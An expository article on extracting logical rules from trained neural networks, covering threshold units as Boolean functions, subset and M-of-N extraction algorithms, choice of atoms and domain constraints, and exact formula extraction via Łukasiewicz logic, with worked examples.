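# Extracting logical rules from neural network layers and checking them for contradictions

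## Reading a neural network as a set of logical sentences

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into sentences of logic, most often of the form "if the input meets these conditions, the network gives that output". A trained network is a large collection of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from inspecting them about how the network treats a whole class of inputs. A person can read a logical sentence, and a computer can test whether it conflicts with others. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject, dates the first extraction method to 1988, and finds that most methods suit networks with few layers. The idea behind the methods comes from a 1943 paper about nerve cells.

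### Networks and propositional logic

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe one case. Every node in a later layer multiplies each value from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

The last layer gives the output, and the layers in between are hidden. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses the same definition with different notation. The simplest choice for σ is the step function, which gives 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise. ReLU returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. The logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a step function, the bias is the negative of the threshold, so a node with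 bias −4 outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 4.

Propositional logic starts from atoms, which are true-or-false statements not built from smaller ones, such as "input a is on". Connectives combine atoms into longer sentences: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (which allows both), → means "if … then", and ↔ means "exactly when". *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example p ∧ ¬q → r, where p stands for "it is raining", q for "there is a roof" and r for "the floor is wet". An if-then sentence is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so this one is true whenever there is a roof, whether or not the floor is wet.

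A sentence is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false to its atoms makes it true, and contradictory if none does. Likewise, a set of sentences is satisfiable if at least one assignment makes them all true, and contradictory if none does. The set {a, a → b, ¬b} is contradictory, although any two of its sentences can be true together. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ assignments, so checking them all always finishes but can take a long time.

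Wurm defines a rule as having a premise about the input alone and a conclusion about the output alone. A rule applies to a network if no input makes the premise true and the conclusion false. It is an implication in one direction only, whereas a sentence with ↔ holds in both directions and so specifies exactly when a node is on and when it is off.

### Threshold units as Boolean functions

If a node's n inputs and its output are all 0 or 1, we can read 1 as true and 0 as false. For each of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns, the weighted sum either passes the threshold or doesn't, so listing the outputs gives a truth table. We can turn any truth table into a formula by writing a conjunction that describes each row ending in 1 and joining these conjunctions with ∨. If no row ends in 1, any contradiction will do. The node therefore computes a Boolean function, a function from truth values to truth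 values, and the formula represents it exactly, whether the weights were trained or chosen by hand.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, worked this out for idealised neurons. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that a fixed number of its synapses must be active together to make it fire, that a signal takes one unit of time to cross a synapse, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether. Their first theorem gives the sentence for any neuron in a net without loops. Take every set S of excitatory inputs whose synapses together exceed the threshold. Then, writing Nᵢ(t) for "neuron i fires at time t",

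Nᵢ(t) ↔ (no inhibitory input fires at t−1) ∧ (for at least one such set S, every neuron in S fires at t−1)

Each non-input neuron on the right-hand side has a sentence of the same kind, so one can substitute that sentence for the neuron and repeat until only inputs remain. This process must end because the network has no loops. Node-by-node rule extraction still works this way.

The second theorem goes the other way, from sentence to net. Their example is an illusion: a cold object touched to the skin for a moment feels hot, while one held there longer feels only cold. With N₁ for the heat receptor and N₂ for the cold receptor, McCulloch and Pitts wrote

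heat(t) ↔ N₁(t−1) ∨ (N₂(t−3) ∧ ¬N₂(t−2))

cold(t) ↔ N₂(t−2) ∧ N₂(t−1)

and then assembled a small net that satisfies both sentences.

Modern nodes differ from McCulloch–Pitts neurons in two minor ways. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron has a positive threshold and cannot fire without input, so no net of these neurons can realise a sentence that is true when all its atoms are false. The simplest example is ¬a, which a modern node computes with weight −1 on a and bias 0.5. Also, a single inhibitory input prevents a McCulloch–Pitts neuron from firing, whereas a negative weight resembles what McCulloch and Pitts called relative inhibition, in which an inhibitory signal only raises the threshold. They proved that nets with either kind of inhibition realise the same sentences, apart from differences in timing.

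McCulloch and Pitts argued that a net that learns has an equivalent fictitious net with fixed connections, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The same reservation applies to trained artificial networks.

Later researchers turned the second theorem into a way of programming networks. *Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) describes a translation that gives each rule of a logic program its own hidden node. In its example, one rule makes r true when p holds without q, and another does so when q holds without p. The hidden node for a rule switches on when the rule's preconditions hold, and it then switches on the output node for the conclusion. Every hidden node in such a network has a meaning because somebody assigned it one. Training does not assign meanings, and *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic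 Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) points out that hidden neurons often add computational power without representing anything symbolically relevant themselves. A threshold node still corresponds exactly to a logical sentence, but that sentence may not express a concept that anyone would recognise.

### A network with eight possible inputs

Take three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes h1 and h2, and one output node o. All three computing nodes are threshold units:

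- h1 is on when 3a + 2b + 2c > 4
- h2 is on when 2b + 2c − 3a > 1
- o is on when h1 + h2 > 0.5

The whole behaviour of the network fits in one table.

| a | b | c | 3a+2b+2c | h1 | 2b+2c−3a | h2 | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
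| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three sentences match the last columns row for row:

- h1 ↔ a ∧ (b ∨ c)
- h2 ↔ ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c)
- o ↔ h1 ∨ h2

Anyone can check this by eye in a table of eight rows, but a table for thirty inputs would have over a billion. The sentences would then have to come from the weights or from a sample of each node's activity.

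In two entries of the table, the sum exactly equals the threshold. The first is h1 when only b and c are on, where the sum is 4 and so does not exceed 4. If the condition were "at least 4", h1 would be on in that row too, and its sentence would become "at least two of a, b and c", which is called an M-of-N rule (here 2-of-3). The second is h2 when all three inputs are on. An active a raises the threshold for b and c from 1 to 4, and together they supply exactly 4, so h2 stays off. The negative weight on a therefore acts as a veto in this network, as in the original neurons, but a slightly larger weight on b or c would turn h2 on.

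Trained networks seldom use step functions, so reading their nodes as true or false needs some justification. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every node ends up close to 0 or close to 1, and they observe that a steeper logistic curve brings this about. If h1 uses a logistic function, its value with a and b on is about 0.73, which is not very close to 1. Making the curve five times as steep raises the value to 0.99. But in the row where the sum equals the threshold, the value is 0.5 however steep the curve is.

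### Working from the inside or from the outside

There are two broad ways to obtain rules from a network like this one. A decompositional method uses the weights or internal activations to find a sentence for each node, then combines the sentences. A pedagogical method uses only inputs and outputs, which in the table above are the columns for a, b, c and o. This classification goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list an "eclectic" class, for methods that examine the hidden nodes but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

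Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed are pedagogical. One attraction of these methods is that they work, in principle, on any trained classifier, whereas a decompositional method depends on the kind of model it was made for. Another is that a network can be queried as many times as needed. Craven and Shavlik used this in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, which treats extraction as a problem of learning from the network's answers to queries. Earlier methods had treated it as a search for rules.

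*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm for building a decision tree from a trained network. The network first labels its own training examples. TREPAN then expands the tree where a new split is expected to increase agreement with the network the most. If too few training examples reach that point, it generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and has the network label those as well. In the experiments, each split was based on at least 1,000 inputs, and no tree had more than 15 internal nodes.

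Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer, while accuracy is the share on which an answer is correct. On a heart-disease data set, the TREPAN trees had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with an accuracy of 84.5% for the networks. On a second data set, where the task was to recognise promoters (stretches of DNA), the trees' accuracy was 87.6%, slightly higher than their fidelity of 85.7%.

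Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. The crude rule "o is on exactly when b is on" agrees with the small network in six of the eight rows, a fidelity of 75%. If b and c always had the same value in the data, only four of the rows would occur, and the same rule would score 100%.

Even full fidelity over all eight rows would leave the hidden nodes undetermined. McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many different nets realise any given sentence, so nobody can infer a unique net from a sample of behaviour. A decompositional method avoids this problem because it starts from the actual net, but errors at single nodes can add up. Towell and Shavlik warn that extracted rules may miss some cases and wrongly include others, mostly because the many small weights the rules leave out have a combined effect.

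The word "consistency" causes some confusion in this literature. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use it as a measure of whether rules from different training runs make the same predictions, which has nothing to do with contradiction. Wurm uses it to mean freedom from contradiction, so a set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them at once.

### What people have wanted from the rules

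Towell and Shavlik wanted to repair expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by specialists. They turned an imperfect set of rules into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted corrected rules from it. The hidden nodes start out with names, and the method assumes that training doesn't much change what those names mean. On two problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules performed at least as well as those from methods that revise rules directly.

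Others have wanted to audit a classifier. Ciatto and colleagues mention looking for kinds of input that a model gets wrong, and for kinds that it gets right through an unethical decision process, which can't be detected from accuracy figures. They connect this with the "right to explanation" that European data protection law has begun to recognise. Craven and Shavlik wanted people who rely on a system to understand how it reaches its decisions, so that they can have confidence in it, and to discover regularities that a network may have picked up but no one had noticed. Wurm wants to verify networks in applications such as autonomous driving and power grids, where certification may require proof that a rule holds.

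These purposes call for different standards. A tree that agrees with its network on 94% of test inputs may help an auditor decide where to look, but it doesn't prove a safety property, because the network could violate that property on the other 6% or on inputs the test never included. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to methods that extract Boolean rules after training, and proposes building networks that can be read exactly as formulas instead. The claim about a gap is too strong as a general statement, since the three sentences for the small network above describe it exactly, and any network of threshold units with 0/1 inputs has equally exact sentences. A gap appears when the nodes take intermediate values, or when the exact sentences are so long that someone has to shorten them.

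The process follows a fairly fixed order. The analyst first decides what the atoms are and when a node counts as true, then gives each hidden node a sentence based on its weights or on a record of when it is active. Substituting the sentences of one layer into those of the next gives sentences about the output in terms of the input. A solver can check whether these sentences contradict each other or known facts about which inputs can occur. Finally, the analyst judges how much the sentences explain about how the network reaches its output.

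## Choosing atomic formulas and truth values

The inputs and nodes of the three-input network above only took the values 0 and 1, so there was little to decide. Most networks take in ages, pixel brightnesses or word vectors, and their hidden nodes output whatever number the activation function gives. The weights don't determine what the atoms are or when such a node counts as true. Two analysts who choose differently can get different logical sentences from the same network without either making a mistake.

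### Atoms from numerical inputs

A binary input is already an atom. The usual way to turn a continuous input into atoms is to choose one or more cut points and test which side a value falls on, as in "age above 40". *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) did this with image patches, comparing each input value with a split chosen for that feature. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) mentions the softer alternative of rescaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and treating the result as a logical predicate.

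Cut points lose information when a high value of one input can make up for a low value of another. Suppose a node is on when x + y > 1, with x and y both between 0 and 1, and the atoms are "x above 0.5" and "y above 0.5". If both atoms are true, the node is on, and if both are false, it is off. If only one is true, the node can be either on, as with x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, or off, as with x = 0.6 and y = 0.1. For inputs spread evenly over the square, the best sentence over these two atoms has a fidelity of 75%. Ten equal intervals per input raise this to 95% but require nine atoms per input, one for each cut point. No finite number of cuts reaches 100%, because cuts parallel to the axes can't exactly reproduce the node's slanted boundary.

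### Inputs that cannot vary independently

Several cuts on one input also produce atoms that depend on each other. Anyone above 60 is also above 40, so only three of the four assignments to "above 40" and "above 60" can occur. Such a restriction on the possible inputs is called a domain constraint. If the extraction omits it, the check for contradictions can miss real ones or report false ones.

The MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks that Thrun and colleagues published in 1991, make a good illustration. Each example is an imaginary robot with six attributes:

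- head shape: round, square or octagonal
- body shape: round, square or octagonal
- smiling: yes or no
- holding: a sword, a balloon or a flag
- jacket colour: red, yellow, green or blue
- tie: yes or no

Networks for these tasks commonly have one binary input per attribute value, for a total of 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 17 inputs. Treating each input as an independent atom would allow 2^17 = 131,072 truth assignments, but only 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432 of them, about one in 300, describe a robot.

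The constraint is that exactly one input per attribute is on. For the jacket this reads

(red ∨ yellow ∨ green ∨ blue) ∧ ¬(red ∧ yellow) ∧ ¬(red ∧ green) ∧ …

with one "not both" for each of the six pairs of colours. All six attributes together need six "at least one" conditions and 17 "not both" conditions.

Without the constraint that each robot's jacket has exactly one colour, a solver can report a clash between the rules "if the jacket is red, the answer is yes" and "if the jacket is yellow, the answer is no". An assignment with both colours true triggers both rules, but no robot has such a jacket. The solver can also miss a real contradiction, because the set {¬red, ¬yellow, ¬green, ¬blue} is satisfiable until every robot is required to have a jacket of one of these colours.

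The constraint also affects how to read the weights. Suppose one threshold node has weight 2 on red, weight 0 on the other three colours and bias −1, while another has weight 0 on red, weight −2 on the other three and bias 1. The first looks like a detector for red, and the second looks like a detector for the absence of yellow, green and blue. They give the same output on all 432 robots, because a robot's jacket is red exactly when it is not yellow, green or blue. They differ only on inputs that never occur, such as a robot with no jacket colour.

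### Pixels, embeddings and human concepts

Cutting each pixel at some brightness, as with other numerical inputs, would produce nearly useless atoms. In XTRAINS, a set of synthetic drawings of trains, each colour image has 152 × 152 pixels, or 69,312 numbers, and the trains appear in varying positions. If a train moves a few pixels to the left, many atoms of the form "this pixel is dark" change their truth value, though it is still the same kind of train. A sentence for "has a long wagon" would need a separate case for each possible position of the wagon.

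Token embeddings pose a different problem. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word or part of a word, and a single number in the list need not mean anything by itself. Where embeddings feed into weighted sums, rotating all the embedding vectors, and the weights to match, leaves every sum unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but the atom "coordinate 17 is above 0.3" is now true of different words. Hidden nodes that take part in several features at once (superposition) cause a similar problem.

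For these reasons, *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) favours explanations in terms of concepts that people understand, for instance that a human has hands and a head. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) treats concepts as primitives for building complex rules, and distinguishes methods that look for a concept in a single neuron from those that look across a layer. One can build the classifier to predict concepts first and compute its answer from them, or train separate classifiers to detect concepts in the activations of an already trained network without changing it.

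de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, took the second route. They started from an ontology, a set of logical definitions for the subject matter, and trained small classifiers to map a network's internal state to its concepts. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, dropped the requirement that the definitions exist beforehand, and learned them from the network. Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a seminar report from Frankfurt on that paper, sets out the procedure:

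1. People who know the subject label some inputs with concepts that seem relevant, such as "passenger train".
2. For each concept, a mask selects some of the main network's activations, and a small "mapping network" learns to predict the label from them. The main network's weights stay fixed. The concept counts as present if the mapping network's output is above 0.5.
3. The procedure discards every concept whose mapping network is less than 90% accurate.
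4. For a larger set of inputs, the mapping networks supply the atoms, and the main network's answers divide the inputs into positive and negative examples. A learning program then searches for a short definition that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Ferreira and colleagues tried this on three networks, each trained on 25,000 XTRAINS images to recognise one type of train with about 99% accuracy. The mapping networks had no hidden layer and learned from 800 labelled images. With eleven concepts on offer, the most frequent results over 20 runs were

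- type A ↔ war train ∨ empty train
- type B ↔ (freight train ∧ long train) ∨ (passenger train ∧ ¬empty train)
- type C ↔ mixed train ∨ rural train

The first and third match the definitions that come with the dataset. The second adds the condition "not an empty train", and Fulde classes it as narrower than the official definition. But a passenger train in these drawings has at least one wagon with a circle inside, and an empty train has no figures in its wagons, so no train can be both. The extra condition therefore only matters when a mapping network makes a mistake.

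Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, report average fidelities to the three main networks of 99.7%, 98.7% and 99.3%. They also repeated the experiment with concepts about single wagons instead of whole trains. The definition of type A then became

(passenger car ∨ ¬freight wagon) ∧ (reinforced car ∨ ¬passenger car)

where each atom says that the train has a wagon of that kind. This amounts to "a passenger car and a reinforced car, or neither a passenger car nor a freight wagon", which is recognisably close to "war train or empty train". Fulde notes that it is neither broader nor narrower than the dataset's definition. Average fidelity for type A fell to 94.6%, with a spread of about ten percentage points between runs. The network was asked the same thing in both experiments, and the vocabulary decided both the form of the answer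 and how reliably the learner found it.

Some concepts were also easier to find in the activations than others. Leite and colleagues searched for the smallest group of neurons that could detect each concept. Four were enough to detect war trains with 99.3% accuracy, better than the 97.2% from all 10,480 neurons in the dense layers. Detecting a freight wagon in the same network took 453 neurons and reached only 92.6%. A successful mapping network shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. The method also depends on people thinking of the right concepts and labelling examples of them, which is easy for cartoon trains. Fulde doubts that the method's success with cartoon trains shows whether it will work on real problems.

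### When a hidden node counts as true

Even with perfect atoms, someone has to decide when a hidden node counts as true. The logistic version of h1 from the small network has the value 0.02 with all inputs off, 0.12 with only b or only c on, 0.27 with only a on, 0.50 with only b and c on, 0.73 with a and one other input on, and 0.95 with all three on. If h1 counts as true when its value exceeds a fixed threshold, the logical sentence extracted for it depends on that threshold as follows.

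| Threshold | Sentence for h1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | a ∨ b ∨ c |
| 0.2 | a ∨ (b ∧ c) |
| 0.4 | at least two of a, b, c |
| 0.6 | a ∧ (b ∨ c) |
| 0.8 | a ∧ b ∧ c |

When the threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.4, a is no longer a necessary condition and becomes one vote among three. Each of the five sentences describes the node correctly under its own definition of "true". A threshold of 0.5 is conventional for logistic nodes, but the next layer doesn't apply it and instead multiplies the actual value, 0.73 or 0.50, by a weight. For a ReLU node the obvious threshold is zero, which treats an output of 0.01 the same as an output of 50.

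An alternative is to record the node's values on many inputs and see whether they form clusters. With the steeper curve from the earlier example, the values of h1 form three groups: four of the eight input patterns are close to 0, three are close to 1, and one stays at 0.5. The analyst can then use three atoms for the node:

- low ↔ at most one of a, b, c is on
- middle ↔ ¬a ∧ b ∧ c
- high ↔ a ∧ (b ∨ c)

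Using three atoms keeps the middle case separate, so that a sentence for the next layer can treat it differently. It also adds the domain constraint that exactly one of the three holds at a time. With the original, flatter curve, the six values are spread fairly evenly between 0.02 and 0.95, so any division into clusters would be arbitrary.

The analyst can also allow more than two truth values. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) uses the degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 for some whole number n, and tests the method on networks trained for the MONK's problems. With n = 5, rounding to the nearest degree would turn 0.73 into 0.8, and with n = 1 only true and false remain. Giordano and Theseider Dupré keep the number of degrees finite partly because some reasoning problems are undecidable (no algorithm can solve them in all cases) when every number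 between 0 and 1 is allowed. Their logic can also express "typical Cs are Ds", where the typical Cs are the cases that belong to C to the highest degree. Such a statement needs no threshold for C, but it doesn't cover the less typical cases.

### Łukasiewicz logic and exact formulas

Degrees of truth need their own versions of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, defines them by simple arithmetic on numbers from 0 to 1:

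- ¬x = 1 − x
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), the version of "and"
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), the version of "or"
- x ⇒ y = min(1, 1 − x + y), the version of "if … then"

For x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, x ⊙ y is 0.3, x ⊕ y is 1 and x ⇒ y is 0.9. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* points out that ⊙ and ⊕ become the ordinary "and" and "or" when x and y are 0 or 1. Some familiar laws also hold for values in between, such as x ⊕ ¬x = 1 and x ⊙ ¬x = 0. Others fail, such as x ⊙ x = x, since 0.5 ⊙ 0.5 is 0.

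Whether an object satisfies a domain constraint can depend on how the logic defines "and". Giordano and Theseider Dupré give the example that nothing is both black and red. An object that is black to degree 0.5 and red to degree 0.5 satisfies this constraint under Łukasiewicz logic, where "and" gives 0 for these values. It violates the constraint under Gödel logic, the other system they consider, because "and" takes the smaller of the two values, which is 0.5.

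Łukasiewicz logic suits neural networks because its connectives add, subtract and clip, much as ReLU nodes do. By McNaughton's theorem, its formulas express exactly the continuous functions from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] with finitely many linear pieces, all with integer coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into an algorithm that takes a ReLU network and returns a formula with the same value at every input. The network's inputs and output must lie between 0 and 1. Plain Łukasiewicz logic is enough for integer weights and biases. Rational weights need an extra operation that divides a truth value by a whole number, and real weights need one that multiplies it by any constant between 0 and 1. According to *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026), earlier researchers had matched these logics to networks whose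 nodes clip their output at 0 and 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) restates the extraction result for integer weights but adds a "mild non-degeneracy condition" on the network.

The algorithm first replaces each ReLU node by nodes with the clipped activation σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). This is possible because bounded inputs give bounded sums. A ReLU node whose sum t never exceeds 2, for example, equals σ(t) + σ(t − 1). The second step writes a formula for each clipped node by removing its inputs one unit of weight at a time, using the identity

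σ(f + x) = (σ(f) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f + 1)

where f is what remains of the weighted sum. Zhang and Bölcskei work through the node σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). Taking out x₁ leaves f = x₃ − x₂ − 1, which is never positive, so σ(f) = 0 and the node equals x₁ ⊙ σ(x₃ − x₂). Taking out x₃ in the same way turns σ(x₃ − x₂) into x₃ ⊙ σ(1 − x₂), and σ(1 − x₂) is just ¬x₂. The node's formula is therefore

x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂)

or roughly "x₁ and x₃ and not x₂". With x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.5, and so is the formula: 0.8 ⊙ 0.8 = 0.6, and 0.9 ⊙ 0.6 = 0.5. No threshold was needed. The last step substitutes the formulas of one layer into those of the next.

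The difficulty is that the formula can be long. If the absolute values of a node's integer weights add up to m, the formula can contain up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of atoms. For σ(3a + 2b + 2c − 4), a clipped version of h1, the bound is 127. But if a, b and c are always 0 or 1, the short formula a ∧ (b ∨ c) describes the same node.

The length of the extracted formula also depends on how the network is built. Zhang and Bölcskei compare deep and shallow networks for the same sawtooth function, which has 2ˢ linear pieces. The deep network applies one simple function s times and yields a formula of length 4ˢ. The shallow network has one hidden layer, and its formula grows in proportion to 2 raised to the power 2ˢ⁺¹. For s = 4, the deep network's formula has length 256, while the shallow network's has a length on the order of four billion. In another experiment, they converted random formulas into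 deep networks and extracted formulas that were almost as short as the originals. This result is encouraging, but a network built from a short formula already has the structure the algorithm needs, and a trained network may not.

Trained networks also rarely have integer weights. In the rational case, the algorithm multiplies the weights by their common denominator. A node with weights 0.37 and −0.52 becomes a sum of 100 nodes with weights 37 and −52, and the bound for each of them is 2⁸⁹ − 1. The version for real weights avoids this explosion because it can take out a fractional weight in one step. It turns σ(x₁/√2 − 2x₂) into

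(x₁/√2) ⊙ ¬(x₂ ⊕ x₂)

which is short and exact, but still has the weight 1/√2 in it. A formula for a large trained network would carry its many weights along in the same way, so someone who couldn't make sense of the weights may not find the formula much easier.

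## Writing a hidden node's sentence from its weights

When every input of a node is 0 or 1, an analyst can often write a short, exact sentence directly from the weights. They list the sets of inputs that raise the weighted sum above the threshold and turn each set into a conjunction.

The node h1 is on when 3a + 2b + 2c > 4. Only {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c} exceed 4, and {a, b, c} adds nothing, because {a, b} is already enough. Joining the two remaining conjunctions gives

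h1 ↔ (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c)

which is the same as a ∧ (b ∨ c), the sentence that matched the table. The shortcut of dropping {a, b, c} relies on all the weights being positive. Turning on another input can then never switch the node off, so a set that is enough by itself stays enough whatever the other inputs do.

### Searching for sufficient sets

The general method is a subset search. In the simplest version that Towell and Shavlik describe, the program tests each input alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on. It writes a rule for each set whose total weight exceeds the threshold, then deletes any rule that a more general one covers.

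An input with a negative weight helps the node by being off, so the search should use its negation. Since ¬a has the value 1 − a, the term −3a equals 3(¬a) − 3, and the condition for h2, 2b + 2c − 3a > 1, becomes

3(¬a) + 2b + 2c > 4

This is the condition for h1 with ¬a in place of a, so the sentence for h2 is ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c).

Mayer-Eichberger (2006), in *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, calls a sufficient set a "coalition" and gives an algorithm that finds all the minimal ones without testing every set. It adds inputs in order of weight, heaviest first, and takes two shortcuts:

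- Once a set is sufficient, the search skips all larger sets that contain it.
- If a set fails even after all the lighter inputs have joined it, the search doesn't try swapping its lightest original member for a lighter one still.

One node in the thesis has weight 5 on c, 3 on d, 2 on a and 1 on b. The thesis uses −1 and +1 for off and on, but in terms of 0 and 1 the node is on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least 8. The search starts with {c}, which gives 5, then adds d to reach 8, so {c, d} is sufficient. Next, {c, a} gives 7, which is too low, {c, a, b} reaches 8, and {c, b} gives 6, which is also too low. Without c, even {d, a, b} gives only 6, so the search can stop. After checking eight of the 15 non-empty sets, it has found the sentence (c ∧ d) ∨ (c ∧ a ∧ b).

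A later layer may also need a formula for when the node is off, for example because its weight on the node is negative. For h1 that formula is ¬a ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬c). Mayer-Eichberger remarks that the minimal "off" sets don't follow easily from the minimal "on" sets, and finds them by repeating the search with the comparison reversed.

An extraction method is sound if every rule it produces is correct, and complete if the rules cover every case in which the node is on. A full subset search on a threshold node with 0/1 inputs is both. It also produces a unique list of minimal conjunctions, because a threshold node never needs the same input both with and without a negation. Analysts may still abbreviate that list differently.

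### When the exact sentence is too long

A node with 20 inputs, all of weight 1, and a threshold of 9.5 is on when at least 10 of its inputs are on. Any 10 inputs are sufficient and no smaller set is, so the exact sentence has one conjunction of ten atoms for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20, or 184,756 conjunctions in total. Mayer-Eichberger's two shortcuts don't help much because the answer itself is this long, and Mayer-Eichberger notes that equal weights can make the list exponentially large. An M-of-N rule expresses the same condition in one line, as "at least 10 of these 20".

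Before Towell and Shavlik, researchers mostly kept the search manageable by limiting it. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, one of the earliest, allowed at most four conditions per rule. It still produced more than 400 rules for one output of a network with 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik. The same limit would produce no rules for the 20-input node.

Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead. Their comparison program, SUBSET, looks for a fixed number of sets of positively weighted inputs whose summed weights exceed the threshold. For each positive set, it then looks for a fixed number of sets of negatively weighted inputs that would bring the sum back below the threshold. Each positive set gives a rule that applies when all its inputs are on and none of its negative sets is completely on.

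Stopping the search for positive sets early leaves out cases in which the node is on, but the remaining rules are still correct. If the program misses a cancelling set, however, it writes a rule that can apply when the node is off, so the result is no longer sound.

Handling positive and negative inputs separately can also miss cases where the node turns on. Suppose the weights of h2 on b and c were 2.1 instead of 2. Either input alone would be enough when a is off, but not when a is on. Together, b and c give 4.2, and subtracting 3 for a leaves 1.2, which is still above the threshold of 1. A program that considered only the smallest positive sets, {b} and {c}, would miss this case. With ¬a as an input from the start, the condition becomes 3(¬a) + 2.1b + 2.1c > 4, and the ordinary search finds all three pairs, so the sentence is "at least two of ¬a, b, c".

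Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's rules often had this kind of structure. In their example, inputs B, C and D have the same weight, and E has the negative of that weight. SUBSET writes four rules for the node, which together mean "at least three of B, C, D and ¬E". Towell and Shavlik therefore designed an algorithm that looks for such groups directly.

### The M-of-N algorithm

The algorithm treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. It has six steps:

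1. Cluster the weights of each node. Every weight starts in a cluster by itself, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its cluster.
3. Remove clusters that make no difference. The algorithm first removes any cluster that could never move the sum across the threshold, given the sums that the other clusters can produce. It then sets the input from each remaining cluster to zero on each training example, and removes the clusters for which this never switches the node on or off.
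4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using a logistic curve at least five times as steep as the original.
5. Write each node as a single rule with a weighted sum and a threshold.
6. Replace the weighted sum by M-of-N conditions if this takes no more than five rules.

A small node illustrates the third step. It has four light inputs with an average weight of 1.1 and three heavy inputs with an average weight of 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one heavy input can't reach it even with all four light ones, because the total is only 10.5. Two heavy inputs total 12.2, which is enough without any light ones. The light inputs therefore never affect whether the node reaches its threshold, and the rule is "at least two of the three heavy inputs".

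For the last step, Towell and Shavlik give the example of a node that is on when

5.1 × (number of B, C, D, E that are on) + 3.5 × (number of X, Y, Z that are on) > 10

This is equivalent to three simpler rules. The node is on if two of B, C, D and E are on, if one of them and two of X, Y and Z are on, or if X, Y and Z are all on.

On h1, the published setting of 0.25 would keep the weight of 3 apart from the two weights of 2. Nothing would change in the averaging, and the last step would produce the exact rule "a and at least one of b, c". With a coarser setting, the three weights 3, 2 and 2 would merge, and each would become 7/3. One active input then contributes about 2.33, and two contribute about 4.67, so with the threshold still at 4 the sentence for h1 becomes

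at least two of a, b, c

The sentence "at least two of a, b and c are on" is wrong in only one of the eight rows, where a is off and b and c are on, so its fidelity to the node is 7/8. Refitting the bias can't fix this, because with three equal weights the bias only determines how many inputs must be on, and "at least one" and "all three" would be wrong in more rows. The error doesn't change the small network's output, because h2 is already on in that row. But it matters when checking the sentences against each other, because the sentence turns h1 on in that row too, and h1 and h2 are never on together in the real network.

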